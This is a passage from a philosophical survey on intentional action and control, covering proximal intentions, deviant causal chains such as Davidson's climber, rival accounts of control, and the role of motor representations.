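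Mele replied to Bumpus and Herdova in 2019. His main objection, which Mele and colleagues repeat, is that they apply an unusually demanding standard for having an intention. The objection has some merit, because an intention to press a key at once leaves a person no time to plan and nothing to plan. Its failure to prompt planning is therefore only weak evidence that it is not an intention. Mele leaves open whether proximal intentions are present in the experiments.

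### Asking ordinary speakers

Bumpus and Botterill make claims about the ordinary concept of intention, which can be tested more simply. If the concept leaves no room for intentions in spontaneous action, many people should say that a person did something intentionally but deny that she intended to do it. Mele and colleagues tested this in two online studies. The first was the survey of 197 people that included the driver and her lunch, and the second had 231 participants. Both figures exclude people who failed attention checks.

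Each participant read short stories in which someone does something simple with little or no thought, and usually causes something else by accident. In one, Carlos is taking part in an experiment and presses whichever of two buttons he feels like pressing, which produces a certain brain wave. In the first study, some participants read that they were helping a Swedish student called Gunnar to speak perfect English, while others read that the researchers wanted to know how they used the words. The cover story did not affect the ratings.

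The first study used statements such as "When he pressed the orange button, Carlos intended to do that." The researchers worried that participants might overlook the word "when" and think of an earlier intention. They also noted that some philosophers say people intend to do things but deny that there are states called intentions. The second study therefore asked whether Carlos "had an intention to do that right then". Only the story about Ivan, who shouts immediately, left out "right then", because the timing was clear. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

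| What the person does | Intended it (study 1) | Did it intentionally (study 1) | Had an intention (study 2) | Did it intentionally (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al turns on his office computer | 6.45 | 6.61 | 6.09 | 6.21 |
| Beth slams on the brakes to avoid a dog | 5.94 | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.07 |
| Carlos presses the orange button | 6.27 | 6.28 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Debby presses a key when she feels like it | 6.35 | 6.45 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
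| Ezra flips a light switch | 6.57 | 6.58 | 5.99 | 6.14 |
| Filomena presses the gas pedal at a green light | 6.45 | 6.53 | 5.90 | 6.07 |
| Greg uses his turn signal out of habit | 6.07 | 5.97 | 5.62 | 5.60 |
| Ivan shouts at a skateboarder who nearly hit him | 5.55 | 5.98 | 5.60 | 5.79 |

Participants almost always judged an action to be both intentional and intended, or neither. Depending on the story, only 1 to 6 per cent of responses in the first study, and 1 to 5 per cent in the second, treated it as one but not the other. Participants also gave low ratings to nearly all the accidental results, with averages between 1.40 and 2.19 in the first study and between 2.08 and 3.02 in the second, so they were not just agreeing with everything. The exception was Greg driving over a plastic bag that he notices but doesn't care about. The average ratings were all slightly above the midpoint of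 4, both for intending to drive over it and for doing so intentionally.

These results count against the idea that ordinary speakers talk of intentions only in connection with planning, but they are less decisive than they look from the high averages. The stories resembled one another, so participants may have followed a pattern they noticed. The descriptions of Carlos and Debby also don't fully convey how spontaneous the movements in real experiments are meant to be. Mele and colleagues acknowledge both problems and the narrowness of their American online sample.

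The proximality condition also concerns what causes a person's bodily movement, and the ratings are weak evidence about that. A participant could agree that Greg intended to signal at that moment and also believe that habit moved his hand. Herdova could accept all the ratings in the table and still deny that the intention triggered the movement. Mele and colleagues allow that she may be right about the experiments, though not for the conceptual reasons she gave.

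### What if something else starts the action?

Herdova (2024) continues the argument in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, defending two claims against Mele. The first is that intentions, including proximal ones, have many functions or dispositions besides triggering actions. The second is that states other than proximal intentions can trigger at least some types of intentional action. The claims support each other. If any state that triggered an action were therefore a proximal intention, Mele would be right by definition. But if an intention has to do more than trigger an action, a state can trigger one without being an intention.

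Proximal intentions also sometimes fail to trigger anything. Asarnow, in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, describes someone who wakes up late and forms the intention to get up now. She is able to get up and doesn't change her mind, but out of laziness she stays in bed for a while before getting up. John Broome thinks this is impossible. He regards an intention as a disposition to act, and a person with such a disposition acts unless something prevents her. So if nothing prevents the late riser from getting up, she does not intend to.

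Asarnow replies that Broome's premises are hard to combine, because the usual reason for treating intentions as dispositions conflicts with Broome's strict view of how dispositions work. Another of Asarnow's examples shows that even someone who is able to act may not act at once on an intention to act now. A driver at a stop sign is able to pull away and intends to, but she notices a dog in the road and gives up the intention before she starts to move.

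Asarnow is interested in what makes the late riser irrational, but the case also raises a difficulty for the proximality condition. Her coming to have the intention can't be the immediate cause of her getting up, because it happened some minutes before. The intention is still there when she gets up, but it was also there while she lay still, so something else must explain why she moved when she did. Perhaps she heard a noise from the street or thought about being late. If the noise was the immediate cause, her getting up fails the condition, although she plainly controlled it.

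The best reply is probably that the noise only removed an obstacle, as lifting a latch lets a spring push a door open. The lasting intention can then be the immediate cause. But a theorist who says this must treat the intention itself, rather than the event of acquiring it, as the cause. Mele's imagined agents, who act only when acquiring an intention initiates the motor signals, would have to form the intention again before they could get up.

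If Herdova is right, the condition needs a larger revision. People surely have direct control over at least some of the actions that, on her view, are triggered by states other than proximal intentions, so the condition cannot require a proximal intention as the immediate cause of those actions. A defender could restrict the condition to cases in which a proximal intention does produce the action, and require it to do so immediately. This would still exclude the climber. However, a proximal intention might produce one of Herdova's other triggers, which then starts the action. Under the restricted condition, the person would lack direct control, even though the condition would have allowed the same trigger if no proximal intention had come before it. It is hard to see why an extra intention should take away the person's direct control.

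It seems better to widen the condition so that the immediate cause may be any controlling state of the agent, not only an intention. Greg's habit of signalling is a possible example. Suppose the sight of the junction activates the habit, which moves his hand to the lever without any intention to signal now. He still doesn't control his hand by controlling something else, so his control isn't indirect. The climber's nervousness is still excluded, because it doesn't represent opening the hand as something to be done. It is debatable whether a habit represents anything in this sense, and if it doesn't, the causal theorist needs another way to distinguish Greg's hand movement from the climber's.

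## Can guidance, sensitivity or reliability replace immediacy?

The proximality condition is not sufficient for control, because the man whose every strong intention opens his right hand meets it without controlling his hand. It may not be necessary either, if Greg, who signals out of habit, controls his hand without meeting it. Several philosophers therefore look for control beyond what triggers an action. Some ask whether the agent could correct the movement while it happens. Others ask whether she would have moved differently if she had intended something different, or how often she would succeed. Any such account has to rule out control in the case of Davidson's nervous climber but not in ordinary actions.

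### Guidance

In a 1978 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling strings. The legs may move in the same pattern, but only the walking spider is doing anything. Frankfurt's explanation was that the walking spider guides its legs. He thought a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, not because of what caused it.

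An agent can guide something without doing anything to it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* defends Frankfurt's view and quotes his example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity moves the car, and the driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he leaves it alone. He still guides it, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci says this passivity is important because if guiding were another of the driver's actions, we would be explaining action by appealing to action.

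The climber fails Frankfurt's test because, once nervousness loosens his grip, he can't tighten it even if he changes his mind. The man whose arm moves to the cup in a spasm also fails it.

Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop repairing the causal theory and develop Frankfurt's idea instead. Because the climber had lost control, we refuse to say that he let go intentionally, and this suggests that control is part of our idea of action. If it is, the right mental causes are not enough to make a movement an action. Di Nucci admits that this argument is not conclusive, since a causal theorist may be able to explain control itself in terms of causes. He does not deny that people have intentions, or that intentions may play some causal role in what they do.

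Mele objected in 1997 that Frankfurt's driver guides the car only because he wants or intends it to keep rolling as it is. Without such an attitude, he would have nothing to be satisfied with and no reason to correct anything. Di Nucci replies that control does not require psychological states as causes. But Frankfurt needs some way to tell an agent's own guidance from the many corrective processes in her body that she doesn't guide, such as her pupils adjusting to the light. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, suggests that guidance belongs to the agent when one of her aims directs it. A follower of Frankfurt could accept this, but would then give mental states a central role again, though not as triggers.

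A party trick is a harder case for guidance. A woman stands in a doorway and presses the backs of her hands against the frame for half a minute. When she steps forward, her arms float upwards on their own. She can stop them, but suppose she is content to let them rise and would help them along if they got stuck. She seems to meet Frankfurt's condition, but she is letting her arms rise, not raising them. Frankfurt can reply that letting them rise is an action, just as letting the car roll is. But then guidance doesn't distinguish raising an arm from letting it rise, which is very close to the distinction Wittgenstein asked about.

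Guidance also seems to exclude actions that are over too quickly to correct. Snapping the fingers is one example, and Kelley adds another, a frog shooting out its tongue at a fly.

### Sensitivity

John Bishop proposed a different condition, which Shepherd (2021) reports in *The Shape of Agency*: an agent exercises control if and only if her behaviour is sensitive to her intention. This means that, across a wide enough range of alternatives, if she had intended something else, her behaviour would have differed to match. The climber does not meet this condition, because his nerves would have opened his hand in the same way if he had intended to loosen only two fingers.

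Erasmus Mayr objects that some abilities are too coarse to pass such a test. He borrows an example from Scott Sehon, in which a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. If the pitcher had tried for 69 or 71, his arm might well have moved at the same speed. The objection seems manageable, because a defender of the test can require only that fairly large differences in intention change behaviour.

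Mayr's second example removes even those differences. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, so he can't wiggle them faster or slower. Another man can't wiggle his ears at all. One day he intends to, and by some deviant route his ears wiggle. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and nothing else about the movement depends on what he intended. Mayr concludes that a sensitivity theorist has to say either that both men acted or that neither did, and that both answers are wrong.

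Shepherd replies that Mayr has looked at too few circumstances. If both men try repeatedly, the first will keep wiggling his ears and the second presumably won't. This distinguishes the two men, but it abandons Bishop's test. Bishop varies the intention and asks whether the behaviour changes with it, whereas Shepherd holds the intention fixed and varies the circumstances. The reply also depends on the second man's success being a fluke. Suppose that intending to wiggle his ears always embarrasses him, and embarrassment always makes them twitch. He would then succeed as often as the first man, and we would need some other reason to deny that he controls his ears.

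Shepherd also argues that control does not require sensitivity. He imagines an agent who can carry out her present plan in many circumstances but could not carry out even a slightly different one. She might be a pianist who has learned one piece by rote and can play it on an unfamiliar piano with cold hands, but can't change a note of it. She seems to control her playing, although Bishop's condition implies that she has little or no control.

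### Success that an agent can repeat

Shepherd's own account begins with control, which he measures by success rate. When a poor batter shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run, we doubt that he had control because we doubt that he could do it again. Suppose a darts player aims at the bullseye a hundred times, in slightly different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch 46 times, and comes within five inches 82 times. Each figure measures his control at a different standard of accuracy. Changing the circumstances may change all three figures.

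A single lucky result is little evidence of control. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd describes a basketball player, Becky, who wants the ball to drop through the hoop without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim and falls in after an odd bounce. Another comes closer to what she planned but bounces out. Shepherd thinks she exercised no more control in the shot that went in, since it succeeded only because of the bounce.

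To say what it is to exercise control on a particular occasion, Shepherd uses the idea of a plan-state. This is a controlling state that belongs to the agent herself and not just to some part of her, such as her early visual system. An intention is the clearest example. She exercises control to a certain degree if and only if:

1. her behaviour matches her plan to that degree;
2. behaving like this is within her normal range in circumstances of this kind;
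3. the causal route that produces her behaviour leads to such a match often enough when her behaviour takes that route in such circumstances;
4. the plan-state is one of the causes of her behaviour.

"Circumstances of this kind" must include everything about the actual situation that affects what the agent does. Suppose a man succeeds at something while he is both anxious and well rested. His success looks like a fluke compared with other occasions when he is anxious, but normal compared with other occasions when he is well rested. Shepherd answers that we have to start from a situation that includes both facts and vary it. Shepherd then explains non-deviant causation as the normal working of causal routes that regularly lead to success.

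The climber probably fails the third clause. Nervousness makes some hands open and others clench, so it doesn't reliably lead to letting go. But it would if his grip were so loose that any disturbance would open it. Shepherd replies that the climber may have planned to let go in a particular way, in which case the loosening would not match his plan. He then considers an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce random movements. Any movement will make it fall, and it intends only to fall. Shepherd accepts that its fall is not deviant, because success is sometimes easy.

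This is harder to accept in the climber's case. If his only plan was to get rid of the weight, and trembling always got rid of it, he would meet all four clauses. Yet he would still have lost control of his hand, and repeating the experiment would show only that he loses control in the same way every time.

The man whose hand opens whenever he has any strong intention raises a similar problem. When he intends to open his hand, the route from intention to movement never fails. Shepherd can reply that the man controls his hand in carrying out this one plan but has little control over it in general. Elsewhere, Shepherd requires a plan-state to move the agent towards her goal partly because of its content. This requirement would exclude the man's case, but it isn't one of the four clauses, and it brings back something close to sensitivity.

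The third clause may also be too strict, because it seems to exclude some rare successes. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds 4 per cent of the time, by the same causal route that leads to his failures. He says that these successes are partly lucky but not deviant. Yet they don't seem to satisfy the third clause, unless 4 per cent counts as often enough.

### Is a high success rate control?

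Mele and Paul Moser had already tried to separate control from dependable luck in their 1994 analysis of intentional action. On their analysis, which Shepherd admires and partly builds on, a person does something intentionally if and only if:

- what she does is an action;
- an intention containing a plan suitably guides her in doing it;
- either the action comes about roughly as her evidence indicates, or she does it through a reliable skill;
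- her way of doing it is predictably reliable, and this depends on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

The climber fails at least the guidance requirement. The clause about evidence covers stranger cases. Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall, red for women and blue for men. She gives one man a slip she believes is blue, but it is white litmus paper, which turns blue when he touches it. He ends up with the right slip, but in a way her evidence gave her no reason to expect. Shepherd thinks a separate clause about evidence is unnecessary, because misleading evidence tends to produce bad plans, and bad plans reduce control.

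He disagrees more sharply about a case that Mele and Moser credit to Michael Costa. Mike will win $20 if he throws two fair dice and gets anything except a double six. He throws, hoping to win, and gets a seven. Only one of the 36 equally likely outcomes is a double six, so his chance of winning was 35/36, or about 97 per cent. Shepherd puts it very close to 92 per cent, which is too low.

Mele and Moser say that Mike did not intentionally avoid a double six. He had no control over how the dice landed, and succeeding only as often as chance would predict is not a skill. Shepherd compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash admits that some misses are his fault, but he misses others even when he concentrates and prepares as well as he can. Shepherd concludes that reliability is the most we can ask of either man, although he concedes that this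 sounds odd in Mike's case.

With the correct figure, Mike is more reliable than Nash. We can make their success rates almost equal by having Mike lose only on a total of eleven or twelve. Three of the 36 combinations give those totals, so he would win 33 times in 36, or about 92 per cent of the time. Even so, the two men seem to differ in how much control they have.

Nash and Mike differ in whether their intentions affect the result. Suppose Nash's chance of making a basket falls from 92 per cent to 1 per cent when he means to miss. Mike's chance of avoiding a double six is still 35/36 even if he wants to throw one. He is like the person in van Inwagen's example who pushes a button and has no control over which light flashes. Making one of the lights much more likely to flash wouldn't give that person control over the colour.

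Shepherd has a good answer if the question is whether Mike acted intentionally. Following Joshua Gert, he imagines someone who sets off a device that has a 92 per cent chance of killing another person. Once she decides to use it, she can't alter the odds, but if the victim dies, she has surely killed him intentionally. She controls whether to set off the device, just as Mike controls whether to throw the dice. A high success rate may therefore be enough for some intentional actions, but it is not enough for control over whether the attempt succeeds.

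### A little control for the climber

Kelley's theory treats reliability and sensitivity as different ways of having control. One basketball player can make a free throw when she is tired or cold, indoors or outdoors. Another can choose to make the ball drop straight in, bounce off the backboard or hit the front of the rim first, but only in very precise circumstances. Kelley thinks both have considerable control over their shots. Frankfurt's idea of guidance fits the player who can make the shot in many circumstances, while Bishop's condition fits the one who can make many kinds of shot.

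Kelley proposes three conditions for controlling a movement under a given description. First, the agent must have the movement as an aim, that is, represent it as something to be brought about. Second, her success must be no accident, so her movement would still have matched her aim if her circumstances or her aim had been slightly different. Third, her aim must help to explain this dependable success, and the rest of the explanation must lie mostly in her own body and mind or in outside means she uses, such as machines or other people who carry out her aim.

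The last condition prevents the theory from counting too much as control. Someone who feels her stomach gurgle may form the aim of digesting her lunch. She will digest it, and would have done so in many other circumstances, but her aim plays no part in explaining this, so she doesn't control her digestion.

Unlike most other philosophers, Kelley accepts that Davidson's climber had a small degree of control over dropping his partner. The climber intended to drop him, his nerves would also have made him do so in a range of similar situations, and he would have held on if he had intended to. Kelley thinks this is much less control than intentional action requires, and perhaps too little for the drop to be an action at all. For readers who think even this grants the climber too much control, Kelley offers to require "the right sort of facts" about the agent's body and mind. That would exclude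 the climber, but we would still have to work out which facts are the right sort.

If the climber controlled his hand at all, as the generous answer implies, he seems to have controlled it directly, because he didn't open it by controlling something else. This is an odd result, and it is more natural to say that his intention had some influence on his hand. We can accept that his nervousness made the drop likely without calling that a weak form of control.

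Kelley has more difficulty with actions that succeed but would have failed if almost anything had been different. Suppose a woman intends to raise her arm and it rises, but almost any change in her aim or surroundings would have made it fail. One could object that these other possibilities don't matter, since she did raise her arm. Kelley replies that we should doubt whether her aim explains the movement, because explanations usually imply something about what would have happened otherwise. This reply is more convincing when the success is a fluke than when a hidden implant is set to freeze her arm, because an implant that never acts seems to take nothing away from her control. Kelley accepts this and says that we should also consider what would happen without the implant. But that makes the theory depend on which circumstances we choose to consider, as Shepherd's does.

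### Which part of the intention did the work?

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, thinks the problem lies in how we describe the causes. He relies on Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning described in as much detail as the effect requires and no more. In Yablo's example, Sophie the pigeon has learned to peck at all and only red things, and she pecks when someone shows her a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is the triangle's being red. Calling it scarlet gives too much detail, because she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, and calling it coloured gives too little.

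McDonnell applies this to the climber. The thought of letting go of the rope unnerved him because it involved deliberately harming someone, not because it involved a rope. The proportional cause of his hand opening was therefore a thought about causing harm, and that thought is not specific enough to match what his hand did. A causal theory that requires every link in the chain to be proportional can exclude the climber however many links there are.

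McDonnell leaves open whether a disproportionate causal claim is false or only misleading. It seems true, for example, that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, even though other poisons would also have killed him. McDonnell argues that a theory of action can avoid the question by adding proportionality as a requirement.

McDonnell's solution depends on why the climber became nervous. Suppose the climber has a phobia about letting go of ropes, and nothing else frightens him, not even the thought of harming people. The detailed thought about the rope is then exactly what it takes to make his hand shake. Every link in the causal chain may be proportional, but the climber has no more control than before. This case is a reason to doubt McDonnell's suggestion that his proposal may extend beyond the examples he discusses.

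### Attention

In *Experts and Deviants*, Wu tries to describe the psychological process that an intention has to set in motion. A person usually perceives many things she could act on and could do many things with each of them. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem. To act, she has to let information about one of them shape one response. If she intends to pick up her cup, for instance, she uses the cup's position to direct her reach. Wu calls this link between what she perceives and how she moves "coupling". On Wu's account, she exercises control when her intention solves this problem by directing appropriate coupling through attention.

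Wu illustrates the influence of intention with a study Alfred Yarbus published in 1967. Yarbus had people look at the same painting with different tasks in mind. When they tried to remember what the figures were wearing, their eyes lingered on the figures. When they tried to remember the objects in the room, they looked at the objects, and when they estimated how long a man in the picture had been away, they looked at the faces. The study is good evidence that what people intend affects what they attend to, but it doesn't show that control consists in this connection.

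Roderick Chisholm's example of deviance shows what Wu has in mind. A nephew intends to murder his uncle, and the thought agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew's intention helped to cause the death, but he did not use his uncle's position to steer the car. In Wu's variation, the uncle is wearing a brightly coloured fur coat that catches the nephew's eye, and the nephew veers into him. In this version, the nephew's attention to his uncle guides his steering, but his intention to murder him did not direct that attention.

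The climber isn't aiming at anything he can see, so Wu turns to the climber's sense of where his hand is and what it is doing. To relax his grip in the normal way, the climber has to use information about the current state of his hand, but his nervousness makes the hand open without his using that information. Wu regards this use of information as unconscious attention but does not insist on that description. Readers who reject it can still agree that the intention must select the right part of the body and use information about that part's state.

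Shepherd objects that the word "appropriate" hides the original problem. Suppose the nephew sees his uncle and intends to run him over. The intention unsettles him so much that his gaze locks onto his uncle and he helplessly steers towards him. His intention has linked the right target to the right movement, but in the wrong way. If Wu says that the link isn't appropriate, he still has to explain why. Shepherd also doubts that a mechanism found in some human actions could define control for every possible agent.

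Skilled actions performed without an intention raise a different problem. Wu describes a fencer whose niece lunges at her with a toy sword in a shop. The fencer parries at once, and Wu doesn't think we need to suppose that she intended to. He regards the parry as skilled and intelligent because of her past training. But he ties control to an intention or a similar state that represents the action. Unless the fencer has such a state, Wu has to say that she did not control the parry. This is uncomfortable because her training seems to have given her more control over such movements.

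### What is left for immediacy to do?

The rival accounts disagree more about the man whose strong intentions all open his hand than they do about the climber.

| Account | Did the climber control his hand? | Did the man whose strong intentions all open his hand? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's guidance | No | No, if the hand opens too quickly to correct |
| Bishop's sensitivity | No | No |
| Shepherd's four clauses | No, unless his nerves reliably open his hand | Yes, in carrying out this one plan |
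| Kelley's three conditions | Slightly | Probably to some degree |
| McDonnell's proportionality | No | No, because any strong intention would have done |
| Wu's coupling | No | No, because what he intended selected nothing |

Some of these ideas can be combined with the proximality condition. A theorist can require that an intention be the immediate cause of an action's start and that the movement be sensitive to the intention's content. She can also add proportionality, and Mele and Moser's analysis leaves room for an immediate cause too. As Brand, Searle and Thalberg recognized, guidance can fill the gap left by a theory that deals only with how a movement starts. But anyone who adds guidance to such a theory must give up Frankfurt's claim that a movement's causes don't make it an action. Wu's account fits a version of the condition on which a lasting intention is the cause. It fits less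 well with the idea that acquiring the intention must trigger the movement, because Wu treats intentions as standing states that make some responses more likely than others.

Shepherd's and Kelley's accounts make the proximality condition unnecessary. Shepherd allows any causal route that is normal and reliable enough, and Kelley even allows one that runs outside the agent's body if the agent uses it as a means. Bishop's condition doesn't require immediacy either, and it handles both men in the table better than immediacy does. The best remaining reason to keep the proximality condition is that a causal route can be sensitive and reliable because another person is reading the agent's intention and carrying it out.

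## Is control still direct when an intention sets up another controlling state in the same agent?

Another person who reads an agent's intention and carries it out is plainly a separate controller. More often, though, another state of the same agent comes between an intention and a movement. For example, a plan made at breakfast leads to an intention to act now, which leads to a motor representation. People also train themselves in habits that will guide their later actions. Because such an intermediate state represents something as to be done, it could lead the agent to do something she doesn't want to do.

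Three questions help to show whether it is a means she uses or simply part of how she moves:

- Is the later state the agent's own, in the sense that its goal is one of hers?
- Can the earlier intention still adjust the later state?
- If she dropped the earlier intention, would the later state stop steering her?

If all three answers are yes, the earlier intention still helps control the movement. If the second or third answer is no, the later state has become independent of the earlier intention. She may still control the movement directly, but not through that intention.

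### From a plan to an intention to act now

Suppose a woman forms an intention at breakfast to drive to her sister's house, and at six o'clock that intention produces a new one, to start the car now. This is compatible with the proximality condition, because the new intention can be the immediate cause of her turning the key.

McDowell denied that there is a second state, and Brozzo (2021) argues for a similar view in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions*. Suppose someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. If she keeps track of the time, ten minutes later she can say that she intends to raise it now. Brozzo thinks this is the same intention she started with, which becomes able to move her when she realizes that the time has come. We already treat desires this way, since a person who wants to keep a three o'clock appointment doesn't need an extra desire at three to get her out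 of her chair.

This argument works best when the content stays the same, but the content often becomes more detailed. In an example from *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions* (Pacherie, 2006), someone decides a few days ahead to go to the hairdresser, without knowing where she will be or which bus will suit her. She thinks about taking this bus, getting off at that stop and pushing this door only when she sets off. Brozzo accepts that such cases involve two intentions but argues that they are of the same kind, because a person can fill in details at any time and both intentions keep working until the action ends.

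The earlier intention remains active after the later one appears. Brozzo borrows an example from Brian O'Shaughnessy, in which a man decides on Monday to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. If he lost that intention halfway across, he would have no reason to go on and would join his friends in the boat. A plan can also correct the intention that carries it out. Suppose a woman who is usually late means to surprise a friend by arriving on time, but traffic is so bad that she would have to speed through crowded streets. As Pacherie describes the case, she may give up on the surprise rather than speed.

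The answer to all three questions is normally yes, but there are exceptions. A woman might forget the plan she made at breakfast to visit her sister, then see a photograph of her sister at six and decide afresh to go. The intention she formed at breakfast plays no part in what she does now, but she controls her hand on the key just as directly. Whether she controls her hand directly doesn't depend on how her intention to act now came about.

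### Picking up a pen

The next step, from intention to movement, is harder to see. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, describes three levels of intention: distal, proximal and motor. In an example from Bridewell (2022), *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, a person has a distal intention to grab a pen from her desk. Her proximal intention picks out a particular pen, and her motor intention selects a way of grabbing it. If her grip fails, she may try a different movement, reach for a different pen or change the plan.

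Pacherie's motor intentions are motor representations that produce the movements they specify. They represent the pen's position in terms of the movements needed to reach it, and its shape and size in terms of a suitable grip. They also depend on what the agent means to do next. People grip a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down, and presumably they pick up a pen differently to write with it than to hand it to someone.

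On Pacherie's account, each level of intention causes the next, and all of them continue to control the action together. The distal intention keeps the action in line with the person's reasons and other plans, the proximal intention fits it to the situation she perceives, and the motor intention makes fast, fine adjustments that she hardly notices.

The level above does not always control these adjustments. Pacherie describes an experiment by Laure Pisella, Yves Rossetti and a colleague in which participants pointed at a green target. On some trials, the target jumped, changed colour or did both just as the hand set off. Participants had to follow the target if it only jumped, but stop if it changed colour. When it did both, they made fast corrections within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds and pointed at the new place instead of stopping. Pacherie concludes that proximal intentions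 do not entirely control motor intentions.

This qualifies the answers to the second and third questions but doesn't reverse them. A motor representation can keep steering a movement for a fraction of a second after the person intends to stop it. But reaching for a pen usually takes longer than that, so the person can still pull her hand back. People directly control a snap of the fingers even though they can't correct it, so a short delay in stopping a reach shouldn't mean they lack direct control of it.

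Whether a motor representation is the agent's own is more debatable. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some motor intentions violate the constraints on intentions. For example, a person should be able to become aware of her intentions and make them consistent with her beliefs, but she has little or no access to the details of her grip. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, reply that motor intentions meet the consistency requirement indirectly, because proximal intentions constrain them from the start and all three levels include monitoring for discrepancies. This shows that motor intentions tend to stay consistent, but not that they belong to the person herself rather than to a part of her, as Shepherd requires of a plan-state.

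Directness doesn't seem to require that much. The motor representation gets its goal, this pen, from the woman's intention and has no rival goal. People with anarchic hand syndrome, by contrast, have a hand that reaches for and grasps things they don't mean to touch. The motor representations are in their own brains, but the goals are not theirs, and changing their minds doesn't stop the hand.

### How does an intention find the right movement?

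A motor representation can take its goal from an intention only if the outcomes they specify match, and philosophers disagree about how this happens. The two seem to have different formats. We usually think of an intention as having content that a sentence can express, which is why it can combine with beliefs in reasoning, whereas a motor representation specifies movement in a form that the motor system can use. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, ask how the two come to specify matching outcomes other than by accident, which is known as the interface problem. They object to the obvious answer, translation between the formats, because nobody knows anything about how it would work.

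Their own solution is that an intention can get part of its content from a motor representation. Someone holding a map can say "follow that route" and point to a line without describing the route. In the same way, an intention might amount to "do that", where "that" picks out an action through a motor representation. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that a person has to know which line to point to, so the proposal assumes the selection it was supposed to explain.

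Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that people acquire special concepts of actions by performing them. A keen fan of figure skating may recognize a triple salchow jump, but only a skater who can do it has this kind of concept. Using the concept in an intention activates a motor schema, a stored outline of the movement with some values left open, such as how far the hand must travel and how much the elbow must bend. Attention to the target helps to fill these in. Critics reply that the original problem recurs in explaining how the concept is linked to the schema. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that people learn the link through practice. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves much of the mechanism unexplained.

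Shepherd proposes that some intentions have both formats. He relies on experiments in which participants reach for a target without seeing their arm, while a screen shows them a false picture of its path. When they deliberately aim at a neighbouring target to compensate, their errors disappear at first, but their reaches later drift because the motor system keeps adapting around the place they aimed at. The intention clearly affects what the motor system learns, but Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that a close connection between two states with different formats could also explain this. *The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025) makes a more radical proposal, which removes the mismatch by denying that intention is an attitude to a proposition.

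We can see why the interface matters for control without choosing between these theories. The man whose every strong intention opens his right hand lacks sensitivity because his interface is defective.

The intention doesn't have to settle every detail. Mylopoulos and Pacherie follow Daniel Burnston in holding that an intention biases the motor representation towards a range of movements, and that perception and context settle the rest. One study used two brands of matchbox familiar in Britain, one 25 per cent larger than the other. Participants opened their hands wider when reaching for a replica of the larger brand, shrunk to the size of the smaller one, than when reaching for a normal box of the smaller brand. Their knowledge of matchboxes affected their grip without their intending it, and they still picked up the box they intended to pick up.

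### Does the motor state come before the action or belong to it?

A motor representation comes between a woman's intention to pick up a pen and the movement of her hand. Whether this violates the proximality condition depends on when her action starts.

On one reading, the motor representation causes the action. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe motor representations as promising candidates for the "most proximal causal antecedents of action". The proximal intention is then at best the next cause back, even when someone picks up a pen or opens a door. If people directly control anything, they directly control movements like these, so the proximality condition, taken literally, would be false of ordinary action.

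On the other reading, the action has already begun when the motor representation starts to guide the movement. This fits Pacherie's 2008 definition, on which an action in the minimal sense consists of a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. The motor intention is then part of the action and can't come between the proximal intention and the action, so the proximal intention may still be the action's immediate cause.

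Anyone who defends the condition in this way has to say that the proximal intention causes only the minimal action. Pacherie also counts the intention as part of an intentional action, and it can hardly cause a whole that includes it. The defender must also place the start of the action before the first signal to the muscles, since the brain selects a motor representation before it sends the signal. But people form motor representations while watching or imagining someone act, so only one that is going to move the body can count as the start of an action.

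The two readings describe the same brain activity in the woman and differ only in which events count as her action. On the second, the condition is met because the action starts with whatever the intention causes first. That makes the condition much less informative than it looked, which is another reason, besides Greg's habit of signalling, to widen it to include any controlling state.

Pacherie's account of routine actions suggests the same conclusion. Without a proximal intention, several motor programs may compete, and the most strongly activated one produces the movement. A man on the telephone might pick up a pen and start doodling in this way, then notice and decide to carry on. From then on, a proximal intention helps control a movement that it did not start.

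On either reading, the woman has direct control of her hand. She doesn't operate her motor representation in order to reach for the pen. If a researcher asked her to activate the representation, she would have to reach for the pen or imagine doing so.

### Can motor representations solve the problem of deviance?

If ordinary movements depend on motor representations, the absence of these representations might explain what goes wrong in deviant cases. Mylopoulos and Pacherie use an example in which John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but emotion overcomes him and he sinks to his knees. They suggest that in many such cases the causal chain lacks a motor intention. The same explanation fits Davidson's climber, since his nervousness didn't specify how his hand should open.

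Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, argues that this is not enough. In Chen's version, John's stress causes cramps that lower him smoothly to one knee while he has a normal motor representation of kneeling. In another case, anxiety makes a golfer's muscles tense and relax in exactly the pattern of his usual swing. In a third, Jane intends to raise her hand at a presentation, but a spasm from a neurological condition raises it. All three have the right intention and motor representation, but Chen holds that none of them acts intentionally.

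Jane's case is the weakest. Chen describes the spasm as entirely unrelated to her intention, so the intention doesn't cause the movement and the two match only by coincidence. The other two cases are closer to the climber's, but the motor representations in them play no part in causing the movement. John has a motor representation, for example, but it is cramps that lower him to his knee. Mylopoulos and Pacherie require the intention to cause the behaviour through the motor representation, so its presence alone is not enough.

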